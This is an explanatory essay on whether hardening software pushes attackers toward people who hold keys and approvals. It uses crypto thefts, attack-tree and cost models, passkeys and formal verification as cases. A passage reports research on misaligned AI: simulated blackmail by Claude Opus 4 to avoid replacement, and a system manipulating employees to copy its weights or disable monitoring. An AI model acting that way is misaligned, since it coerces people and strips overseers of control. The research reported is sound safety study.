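# Does stronger technical security turn AI-driven attacks on the people who hold keys and approvals?

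## What the claim says and who makes it

In security, displacement means that attackers switch to another method or target because defenders have made the first one harder. Since about 2025, security firms and some writers on AI have predicted displacement toward people. They argue that as software, cryptography and login systems become harder to break, attackers will turn to the people who can open those systems legitimately: administrators, help-desk staff, people who sign transactions, and employees of AI companies.

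The theft from Drift Protocol on 1 April 2026 is the sort of event they have in mind. Drift runs an exchange for cryptocurrency derivatives on the Solana blockchain. The five members of its Security Council held signing keys, and any two of them could approve an administrative change, an arrangement known as threshold approval. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell, attackers linked to North Korea began building relationships with Drift's staff in autumn 2025. They posed as a trading firm, attended conferences, helped fix minor issues and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Eventually two council members signed transactions that handed over administrative control, without realising what they were signing. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely,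 so the attackers could hold the signatures until they were ready to use them. Once in control, they introduced a fake token as collateral, inflated its price and withdrew about $285 million in real tokens within minutes.

The signatures were valid, so the software carried out what two authorised people had apparently approved, and nobody had to break the cryptography. Other technical controls may still have failed. Nexus Mutual's incident report, *Drift Protocol*, traces the approvals to malware that reached at least two contributors' devices through a malicious code repository and a fake app. BlockSec, a blockchain security company working from public data before Drift had published a full account, attributed the approvals to phishing or misleading signing requests.

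### The terms

A credential holder is a person whose key, login, signature or approval is enough, alone or combined with others', for a system to allow an action. Each member of Drift's council was a credential holder. Help-desk workers who can reset a colleague's password are too, as are volunteers who can publish a new version of a widely used program.

An attacker takes a technical route to an asset by defeating software, hardware or cryptography without needing a person's mistaken consent, for example by finding an unpatched flaw in a file server and copying the files. An attacker takes a human route by getting an authorised person to hand over access or approve a harmful action. *AI is supercharging cyberattacks—and most companies aren’t ready* (Nolan, 2026) describes how criminals used AI to imitate a finance chief's face and voice on a live video call and got an employee to wire them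 roughly $25 million.

Many real attacks combine technical and human elements, and the test is whether the attack needed somebody's mistaken consent. One example is the theft of $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), hackers tampered with the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. Three of six signers then approved a transaction that looked ordinary but gave the hackers the wallet. An expert told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the signers had not verified the full details on the hardware device. The tampering was technical, but the theft required three people to consent by mistake, so this was a human route. Drift was too if the council members themselves signed in error, but not if malware produced the signatures without their knowledge.

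Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into breaking security, for example by calling and pretending to be a locked-out executive. The human route is slightly broader because it also includes cases where the person is neither deceived nor pressured, such as an administrator who sells a password.

The attacker may also be the AI system itself. In misuse, people do harm with an AI system as their tool, as the criminals on the video call did. In misalignment, an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) cites simulated scenarios in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and tried to blackmail an engineer to prevent it. The distinction matters to defenders because refusing service to criminals does not stop a model inside the company from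 acting for its own ends.

### Four statements in one

The claim bundles together four statements, each of which can be false:

1. *Technical routes are getting dearer for attackers.* This fails if attackers find and use new flaws faster than defenders close old ones.
2. *Human routes are not getting dearer at the same rate.* This fails if employers make their people equally hard to exploit, for instance with phishing-resistant credentials: login secrets tied to a device and to the genuine site, so that a person cannot type them into a false one.
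3. *Attackers switch when relative costs change.* This fails if they stay with the skills they have, give up, or use the same technical method on a less protected victim.
4. *AI strengthens the switch.* This fails if AI cheapens both routes by the same factor, or cheapens the technical one more.

The statement about switching assumes that the two routes are substitutes, though its supporters rarely say so. At Drift they look more like complements. The malicious repository that Nexus Mutual describes exploited a known flaw in a code editor, and fixing that flaw would have closed one of the attackers' two ways onto contributors' devices. When an attacker needs a software flaw to reach or fool a person, better software also protects the person. Criminologists' term for this would be diffusion of benefits, which means that protecting one target also reduces attacks on others, the opposite of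 displacement.

AI can help attackers find software flaws and write convincing lies, and it can help defenders patch those flaws and filter out those lies. It affects displacement only through its net effect on the cost of attacking people relative to attacking software, so evidence about any one of these four uses can't establish that effect.

### Two claims that are easy to mistake for it

People may always have been the easiest way into a system. In "The Human Factor", a chapter of *Secrets and Lies* (2000), Bruce Schneier argues that secure hardware, software and networks would not be enough, because somebody has to use the system, and that interaction is the biggest risk of all. In the opening chapter of *The Art of Deception* (Mitnick, Simon and Wozniak, 2003), the former hacker Kevin Mitnick recalls telling the US Congress that he could often get passwords by pretending to be someone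 else and asking. More recently, Andy Piazza, who works on threat intelligence at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, told TechInformed that "system exploitation is hard" and "human exploitation is a little bit easier."

All three describe a level, not the change that displacement would require. If fooling a clerk was already easier than breaking into the server, attackers who wanted the easier way in were already targeting the clerk before the server improved. Only attackers who used to find the server easier have a reason to switch, and there may not be many of them. *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape* (O'Neill and Heiding, 2025) mentions studies that trace more than three-quarters of malicious cyber operations to social engineering. Taken at face value, that leaves less than a quarter that could still shift to targeting people.

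Attacks of every kind may instead be rising together. O'Neill and Heiding also report that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. A shift from technical break-ins to phishing would produce such a rise, but so would a general increase in cybercrime. Distinguishing the two requires a count of technical break-ins over the same years, and ideally a record of the same attackers changing their methods.

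Figures from the security industry can have the same gap. In *The Technical Wall and the Human Door* (2026), Doppel, which sells protection against impersonation, uses its own alerts to argue that there is a shift toward attacks on people. Attacks by telephone and text message more than doubled from one month to the next, while the number of spoofed web domains barely changed. But spoofed domains are also used to fool people, so the figures compare two kinds of deception and don't count software break-ins.

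### Who holds the claim, and why

Doppel states the full claim more plainly than anyone else. It says that AI speeds up patching, which closes "technical doors", and that attackers then turn to "human doors". Dune Security's *Social Engineering Is About to Be the Only Game in Town* goes further and says the technical attack surface is "collapsing". It argues mainly that AI systems have begun to find and fix flaws faster than any human team could, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, while nobody can patch a person's judgement.

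Dune Security sells software that scores employees by the risk they pose, and both articles end by recommending the company's product. This interest is a reason to check the evidence closely, though it does not make the argument wrong. The evidence is thin. Dune Security offers three incidents: the $25 million video call at the engineering firm Arup, a phone call that deceived the help desk at MGM Resorts, and a text-message and fake-voice attack on the software company Retool. All three date from 2023 or early 2024, well before the AI bug-hunting that is supposed to have driven attackers away from software. Dune Security also writes in the same article that the user has always been the real attack surface. That is the older claim about levels, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that attackers have pivoted.

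Policy writers approach the question differently. O'Neill, who had recently left a research post at Harvard, and Heiding, a research fellow there, argued in May 2025 that language models suit deception because deception tolerates error. A false email need only be close enough to the truth for the reader to fill in the rest, whereas an attacker guessing the password to an encrypted device needs exactly the right one. They therefore expected AI to become good at fooling people sooner than at breaking into systems. This supports the idea that attacking people is getting easier. They did not argue that technical attacks are getting harder, and in fact thought AI would strengthen attackers "across the board". Their forecast about which would come first has also held up poorly, since barely a year later Nolan was reporting on widely accessible AI systems that could find software flaws and turn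 them into working attacks within hours.

AI safety researchers Dassanayake and colleagues write that humans are "often the weakest link in cybersecurity systems", a view they take from existing security research. They extend it to attacks by a misaligned system inside an AI company. Such a system might try to copy out its own model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), gain wider access or switch off its monitoring. Ordinary computer security hinders all three, but employees can grant them, and employees at every level talk to the system daily. They count bribery, blackmail and sincere persuasion among its possible methods, as well as deceit. They did not think that the models of mid-2025 could carry out an advanced attack of this kind, and they present manipulation as an *additional* route alongside software exploits. Their argument therefore doesn't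 depend on attacks shifting toward people in the wider world, only on a system being able to choose between routes and manipulating employees being one of them.

The human explanation is now close to the standard view in the cryptocurrency business. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) appeared the day after the Drift theft, when outside observers were still speculating about social engineering. Hypernative, another security vendor, accepts that account of how attackers get in but objects that it does not explain why they can then take so much money. Drift had set its timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and execution, to zero seconds. On this view, the deceived signers and the timelock setting were each half of the failure.

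### The case against

The main objection is that AI also makes software easier to attack, perhaps more than it makes people easier to deceive. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity chief at the US National Security Agency, writes in Joyce Cyber's *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that, given enough computing power, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos finds a way into essentially everything it is pointed at. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares the model with defenders, will harden a few large platforms such as those of Apple, Microsoft and Google, but Joyce worries about the rest of the internet. If he is right, most attackers have no reason to switch from attacking software to deceiving people, since attacking software has just become easier.

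Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Nolan that defenders have the advantage and that Mythos has helped Amazon permanently eliminate whole classes of weakness. He added that the model only performs well alongside experienced engineers, because it raises too many false alarms on its own. Amazon has many such engineers, but most regional hospitals and small software firms do not. Schmidt and Joyce can both be right if technical attacks are getting harder at some organisations and easier at others.

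The timing of displacement may matter as much as its size. Schneier argues in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that tools for finding flaws are worth more to defenders, because a patched flaw is gone for good. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, agrees about the long run but expects a rough 2026 and 2027 because patches reach users slowly. In *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues*, written in November, six weeks into a wave of AI-discovered flaws, the pseudonymous hiblick (2026) hopes the network will end up safer, though attackers could still exploit human weaknesses. Read this way, displacement is a forecast about the years after the patching, so present-day attacks are a poor test of it. The forecast is itself uncertain, and Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) begins its predictions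 by acknowledging that nobody knows how much AI will improve attack or defence.

### Where to start checking

Someone responsible for a particular system should first ask whether its technical routes are getting harder to exploit on *that* system, rather than on Amazon's. If an old, unpatched flaw still lets attackers in, they have no reason yet to switch to targeting people, and the patch comes first. The next step is to work out what it would take to get each credential holder, or enough of them together, to approve something harmful. The answer is useful even if stronger technical security doesn't push attackers toward people, because a human route that was always easy to exploit needs guarding anyway.

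It is harder to establish whether attackers switch from technical systems to the people who hold keys and approvals, because one organisation sees too few attacks to tell and has to rely on other people's records. The effect of AI is the last question, since AI can strengthen a switch only if there is one. Answering it requires considering how AI affects technical attacks and attacks on people together.

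## Compare what each route costs an attacker

An attacker who can reach an asset through either a flaw in a server or the administrator who runs it has reason to pick the cheaper route. Security engineers have had a standard way to estimate both costs since 1999, and economists have also modeled what happens when the defender fixes the cheaper route and the attacker looks for another.

### Attack trees

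In *Attack Trees* (1999), Schneier puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down further. In his example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation and come back later. The thief can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, for instance with a bribe.

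At an OR node, the thief needs only one branch, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. At an AND node, the thief needs every branch, so their costs add up. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud. Requiring two people to approve a payment also creates an AND node. Calculating the cost of each node from the bottom of the tree upwards gives the cost of the cheapest attack on the whole system.

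Schneier uses invented prices to show what happens when a defender strengthens one branch. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the safe's combination, for $20,000. If the employer pays that person enough to raise the cost of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, presumably to hire thugs to threaten the person. Making the bribe $60,000 more expensive therefore adds only $40,000 to the thief's cost.

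Sometimes a stronger defence adds no protection. Users of the email encryption program PGP worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. Schneier points out that an attacker could record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's computer far more easily than break either key. Doubling the key length therefore made the easiest attack no harder. It also didn't push attackers towards other methods, because no sensible attacker was trying to break the key.

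The calculated cost may be too high if the defender forgets a route. Schneier recommends passing the tree to colleagues, over months if necessary, and accepts that something may still be missing. The calculated cost may also be too low, since attackers don't have the defender's diagram. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which applies attack trees to known attack campaigns, assumes the attacker knows every listed route and its odds. That gives a worst case, but only across the routes on the list.

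### Weakest links, once and repeatedly

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, published in 2004, was interested in the defenders. Several people protect a system and each decides how much effort to make. Varian compares them to the builders of a city wall. If the strength of the whole wall matters, their efforts add up. If the enemy comes over at the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts, which is the weakest-link case. (In a third case there are several walls and only the highest matters.)

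In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person. So nobody ends up more careful than the person who benefits least from care relative to the effort it takes. If people differ in how hard they find it to be careful, adding more of them makes the system less reliable. A company has this problem if any one of its forty administrators can reset the finance director's password, and hiring a forty-first makes it slightly worse.

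Varian then adds an attacker. If the defender's cost of protection relative to potential loss is lower than the attacker's cost relative to potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attempts. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort. Varian's attacker can increase effort or stop but can't change route, so attacks in his model cannot shift from software to people.

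Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled how attackers change route in what they called the iterated weakest link. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to guard against, knowing what each defence costs but only roughly what each attack would cost. The attacker knows the attack costs exactly and uses the cheapest unguarded attack if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and fixes the weakness, and then the next round begins.

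The paper's main example has 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, each further one costs $1,000 more than the last, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. With no uncertainty, the best plan is to block the eleven cheapest attacks, since the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once should buy twelve defences and earns a 31% return. A defender who can watch for attacks and repair weaknesses should start with nine and earns 53%, although attacks occur in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. With even more uncertainty, the defender who can invest only once should buy nothing and is attacked in every round, while the one who can repair later should start with seven defences and is attacked in about 16% of rounds.

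Böhme and Moore therefore argue that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending. This holds when each breach is small. In their example, a successful attack costs 2.5% of a $1 million asset, so the defender can afford to learn from it. But Drift lost about $285 million in one attack, and a company whose model weights are stolen can't make them secret again. Defenders facing losses like these should not wait for an attack to reveal the weakest link. Work done before a system goes into use can replace some of that waiting. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model with secure software engineering, which raises the attacker's costs and reduces the defender's uncertainty.

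The iterated model assumes that the attacker switches immediately and at no cost, so it can't serve as evidence that real attackers switch. Böhme and Moore also give a real example from payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply, faster than the banks had expected. The criminals kept stealing from cardholders and looked for places where the new check didn't apply, but they did not necessarily start deceiving bank staff.

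### Cost per success

A cheap attack that nearly always fails may be dearer than an expensive one that usually works. To compare them, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If one attempt in twenty works, an attacker needs twenty attempts on average and pays for all of them. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) also counts the cost of a step whether or not it succeeds. On average, the attack is worth making when the prize is bigger than the expected cost per success.

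The chance of success has to be estimated for the whole attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which automated phishing got a 54% click rate, but someone who clicks may still refuse to approve a payment.

In an example with invented figures, a company holds something worth $1 million to an attacker. An attempt by the technical route costs $100,000 and works half the time, so a success costs $200,000 on average. An attempt by the human route costs $15,000 but works one time in twenty, so a success costs $300,000 on average, and the attacker chooses the technical route.

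The company now hardens its software until a successful technical attack would cost $1.2 million. That is more than the prize, so the attacker would give up if there were no other route, but the human route still costs $300,000. The attacker's cost has therefore risen by only half, even though the software is six times as expensive to break. Hardening the software beyond $300,000 made no difference to this attacker. It would matter if the company also made its staff harder to exploit, and if both routes cost more than $1 million, the attack would no longer be profitable.

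AI then cuts the cost of an attempt on a person to $3,000 and doubles the chance of success to one in ten, so each success by the human route costs $30,000 on average. Whether attackers favor that route also depends on how AI changes the cost of the technical route.

| Situation | Technical route | Human route | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unhardened | $200,000 | $300,000 | Technical |
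| Before AI, hardened | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | Human |
| AI cheapens only the human route, unhardened | $200,000 | $30,000 | Human |
| AI cheapens only the human route, hardened | $1,200,000 | $30,000 | Human |
| AI cheapens both routes tenfold, unhardened | $20,000 | $30,000 | Technical |
| AI cheapens both routes tenfold, hardened | $120,000 | $30,000 | Human |

If AI makes both routes ten times cheaper, it doesn't change which route is cheaper at either company. The hardening caused the switch to people, and AI only reduced the price. But the lower price can make a hardened company worth attacking. A company with $100,000 worth stealing is safe from attackers who weigh cost against gain when each success costs them $300,000, but not when it costs $30,000.

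The example leads to a testable prediction that hardened organisations should see more attacks on people, and unhardened ones more software exploits. This holds only if AI affects the cost of both routes to a reasonably similar degree. With the human route at $30,000, attackers would prefer people even at the unhardened company unless AI made technical attacks at least about seven times cheaper. If AI made them more than forty times cheaper, attackers would prefer software even at the hardened company.

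### Where the sums mislead

The formula treats every attempt as independent, but real targets notice failed attempts. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) assume that an attacker's odds against a given defence never improve with repeated failure, and that the defence locks the attacker out after a set number of failures. Suppose the company in the example warns all its staff after five failed approaches, and the warning locks the attacker out of the human route. The attacker's chance of ever getting in by that route is then 23% at odds of one in twenty per approach, and 41% at the AI-assisted odds of one in ten.

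This matters most to attackers who want one particular asset. A gang that targets hundreds of companies still spends the same per success on average, because it moves on after the warning. A failed software exploit may be even less repeatable. If "works half the time" means that half of all companies have left a flaw unpatched, trying again at a patched company is useless.

Attackers who only want money can also rob a different company, an option that a single company's attack tree leaves out. In the example, before AI, robbing the hardened company through its staff costs $300,000, while robbing an equally rich unhardened neighbour through its software costs $200,000. An attacker who is good at exploits can keep using them by switching to the neighbour. The hardened company may then see fewer attacks in total, even though a larger share of them target its people. A test of the prediction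 therefore needs to compare both the number and the mix of attacks at each kind of organisation.

Costs also depend on who is attacking. Schneier notes that bored graduate students probably won't try bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals may be willing to risk jail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* adds that a price list based on hiring specialists will be wrong for an attacker who already has the skills, and suggests estimating time instead. Switching to a route that requires new skills is expensive. If, before AI, a gang of exploit writers had to spend $800,000 on learning to impersonate executives, their first attack by the $300,000 human route would cost $1.1 million. That is more than the prize, so they might give up or choose another target.

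AI can supply skills an attacker lacks, which makes it easier to switch from attacking systems to attacking people, or the reverse. It opened the technical route for a criminal with limited technical ability, described by Jackson and colleagues, who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to break into networks and extort 17 organisations within a month.

The amount an attacker can gain can also differ between routes. According to an article on the *weakest link fallacy*, a properly designed system does not fail just because its weakest link does. In the article's example, criminals abuse a payment card number, but the operator blacklists it, card readers stop accepting it, and the fraud ends before it has cost much. The same applies to people. If a company's limits mean that one deceived employee can release at most $25,000, a human route that costs the attacker $30,000 is no longer profitable,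 even though the employee is as easy to deceive as before.

Finally, the technical and human routes may share steps, and Tan and colleagues use a small example to show how much this can matter. An attacker can take a slow but certain route, or complete one preliminary step that opens up twenty quick follow-up attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. Suppose the preliminary step is getting into a company's internal chat, and the follow-ups are messages to twenty colleagues. If the defender assesses each message separately and counts the preliminary step every time, the slow route looks best. But the attacker only has to get into the chat once, and then has an 88% chance that at least one colleague falls for a message. On a scale where an instant success scores 1 and a failure 0, the slow route scores 0.08 and the chat route 0.18.

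Tan and colleagues also let the attacker change course after each success or failure, instead of committing to the cheapest path at the start. This is closer to Nexus Mutual's account of Drift, where malware on contributors' devices came before the approvals. Defenders do well to spend money on blocking a shared first step, because that makes everything that follows more expensive for the attacker.

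### Working with numbers nobody knows

A defender will rarely know any of these costs to within a factor of two. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered using attack trees to estimate how much AI adds to cyber risk, but chose Bayesian networks built from broader steps instead. They reasoned that a tree for one "typical" network would miss the differences between networks, that data detailed enough for a tree are scarce, and that experts would have to estimate too many numbers.

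A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities. Each quantity is a node with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which quantities influence which others. When new evidence changes one node, the defender recalculates the rest. Jackson and colleagues recommend the method for setting limits on acceptable AI cyber risk. They sketch a network for phishing in which AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious message.

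The earlier worked example can become a small network, again with invented numbers. The company's security chief thinks there is a 70% chance that the hardening works and an 80% chance that AI has made deceiving staff ten times cheaper. A model that is good at deception is probably good at hacking too, so the network has an edge from the cost of deception to the cost of technical attacks. The security chief puts the chance that AI has made technical attacks ten times cheaper at 60% if it has done the same for deception, and at 20% if it hasn't.

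Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and the costs from the example determine the cheaper route in each. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which the human route wins gives 77%. The security chief can then ask what further information would be worth having:

- If a test shows that the hardening has failed, the chance that the human route is cheaper drops to 32%. If the hardening certainly works, it rises to 96%.
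- If AI has certainly made deception cheaper, the chance is 82%. If it certainly has not, 56%.

On these numbers, a sensitivity analysis shows that the company would learn more from testing its own software than from finding out how persuasive AI has become. The company can also use the network to update its estimates after an attack. If attackers always take the cheaper route and one comes in through the staff, the probability that the hardening works rises from 70% to about 88%. Real attackers are less consistent, so a real attack through the staff would be weaker evidence that the hardening works.

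Murray and colleagues did this on a larger scale for nine kinds of attack. They combined the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Experts and simulated experts gave ranges, and the researchers drew random values from them many times to get a spread of results. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage, and all four quantities contributed. Cost per success alone would have missed part of this increase because it leaves out how many people will try.

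They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their comparison between software and people is also limited because they had no suitable test of AI's ability to deceive, so they estimated its effect on social engineering from its scores on hacking tasks. If AI's progress at deception differs from its progress at hacking, their results can't reflect that difference.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies' reports, a major source of data, may overstate threats such as phishing to sell products. A defender who uses such reports to estimate the odds that an attack on people succeeds will tend to conclude that attackers should prefer to target people. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of data, and acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for turning AI test results into probabilities.

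## Check how far the technical route has closed

The argument for displacement holds only if technical attacks are getting more expensive. For some systems they are, because many people now have logins that they can't give away to a fake website, AI has made it cheaper to prove properties of software, and developers are fixing flaws at record rates. But in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two AI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, at a typical cost of a few hundred dollars.

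### Logins tied to the genuine site

Users know their passwords, so they can type them into the wrong page. A passkey replaces the password with a secret that stays on the user's devices and that the user never sees. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, works in the same way:

1. When the user registers with a site, the device creates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and sends the other, the public key, to the site. It files the pair under the site's domain name, such as bank.example.
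2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
3. The browser adds the address of the page that the user is actually visiting, and the device looks for a key filed under that domain.
4. The user confirms with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address together.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

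Suppose an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the bank's login page at a different address. The device has no key stored for that address, so it has nothing to sign with. The criminals could relay a real challenge from the bank, but the browser fills in the address, not the employee, and the bank would reject a signature containing the wrong address. An old signature is useless too, because it answers an old challenge. A six-digit code sent by text message has none of these protections. The employee can type it into the fake page, and the criminals can enter it at the real bank seconds later.

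A 2019 study by Google and two American universities found that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't get in because Cloudflare also required a hardware key.

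Passkey adoption is well short of complete. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, reported that across large members including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, users had set up a passkey on 36% of accounts and used one for 26% of logins. Many accounts with a passkey still accept a password or have a weaker recovery process, and an attacker can pick whichever is easiest.

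Passkeys don't fit neatly into the argument for displacement because they make both the technical and human routes harder. A site that stores only public keys has no passwords for a hacker to steal, and an employee who logs in with a passkey has no password to give to a phisher. Someone who still wants to exploit that employee has to get something else from them, such as an account reset or approval of a payment. A passkey shows who is logging in, but not whether that person understands what they approve afterwards.

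### Proofs about software

Testers can try only some of the inputs a program might receive. Formal verification can cover all of them by proving mathematically that the program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of the verification company Runtime Verification, describes seL4 as about 8,700 lines of code with a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

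In 2009, the developers of the seL4 kernel published a proof that its code can do only what its specification allows. They wrote the specification as an abstract description of what the kernel should do, followed by a more detailed one. If the specification lets a program use only the memory it has permission to use, no input from an attacker can make the kernel break that rule. A computer checked each step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the developers' reasoning.

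Formal verification took experts years, so it remained rare outside small, critical programs. AI has begun to change that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing software, or feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

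A fuzz test calls a library at a chosen entry point with one input after another. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input within a size limit could make the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 MB. The proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors (where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't) and failures of checks that programmers wrote into the code.

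The proofs run to about 180 million lines. By OpenNET's figures, a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a program called Rocq checks every step.

Memory-safety errors are a good target for formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to them, close to the share Microsoft and Google have reported for some of their own products. But proving that a library never crashes is much less than the developers of seL4 proved, because a library that returned the wrong data without crashing would still pass. Claude proved something closer to the seL4 result for one piece of code, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the published standard.

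Anthropic's proofs also cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, while most office computers and servers use x86 or Arm processors. The same library compiled for one of those is a different program and needs its own proof. Work on x86 is at an earlier stage. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what two security firms believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a Linux process running a complete x86 program from start to finish.

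### What a proof leaves out

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but somebody still has to make sure it's the right theorem. For example, a bank could prove that its software never pays out without a manager's approval and still forget to specify that the manager can't also be the person asking for the money.

This sort of mistake is more likely if AI writes the specification as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example in which Cornish and colleagues asked an AI system to translate a false statement into formal language. The statement was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system's translation made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, an AI agent's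 formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

A proof may also describe a different program from the one in use. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it wrote essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. The description passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

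Mechanical translation reduces this problem. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use conventional tools to translate cryptographic code into a formal language, and use AI only to complete the proofs. Anthropic and Theorem start from the compiled program, so they don't rely on an AI system's reading of the source code.

Even a faithful proof may cover only part of a system. In October 2025, two companies announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Seven months later, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts.

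The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. Researchers have since written proofs that assume less. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses AI agents to help verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, against a description of the computer that includes interrupts, memory translation and power failures. But no such proof covers a chip that departs from its description because of a manufacturing fault or tampering.

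For displacement, the most important omission is the case where an authorised person gives a valid but mistaken command. If someone tricks an administrator into giving a malicious program access to a file, seL4 will correctly enforce that permission. Similarly, a proof that a payment system never acts without two genuine signatures would not show that the signers knew what they were signing.

Correct software also doesn't protect the operations around it. In April 2026, attackers stole $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge, which moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. According to Runtime Verification's analysis, every component on the blockchain that auditors had examined performed exactly as specified, and the attackers compromised the operations outside it. An audit is weaker than a proof, but a proof that those components met their specification would not have prevented the theft. The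 case doesn't show that attackers switched to targeting people, since they can also break into a company's operations by technical means.

### Proposals to prove that AI is safe

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending formal verification from ordinary software to AI systems. They argued that developers should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements specified by humans, and that AI would soon be able to do much of the proving. Anthropic's results support the second claim for ordinary programs.

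David Dalrymple and colleagues divided the task into three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Both proposals leave people to decide what counts as safe. Anyone who can change the specification or approve an exception to it is therefore a credential holder, and an attacker or the AI system itself might try to deceive that person. Ruling out such deception by proof would require a world model that predicts how people respond to what the system tells them. This is harder than describing a processor, which is already difficult even with documentation.

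### Bugs found and bugs fixed

AI can also make software safer without proving anything about it, by finding flaws for developers to fix. Mozilla announced in April 2026 that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing that month, it said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found by then still had no patch.

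In the verification project with Theorem, Claude tried to prove that the libraries could not fail. In the process, it found hundreds more bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. One was in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text. Attempting a proof is a good way to find bugs because the proof cannot be completed where the code is wrong.

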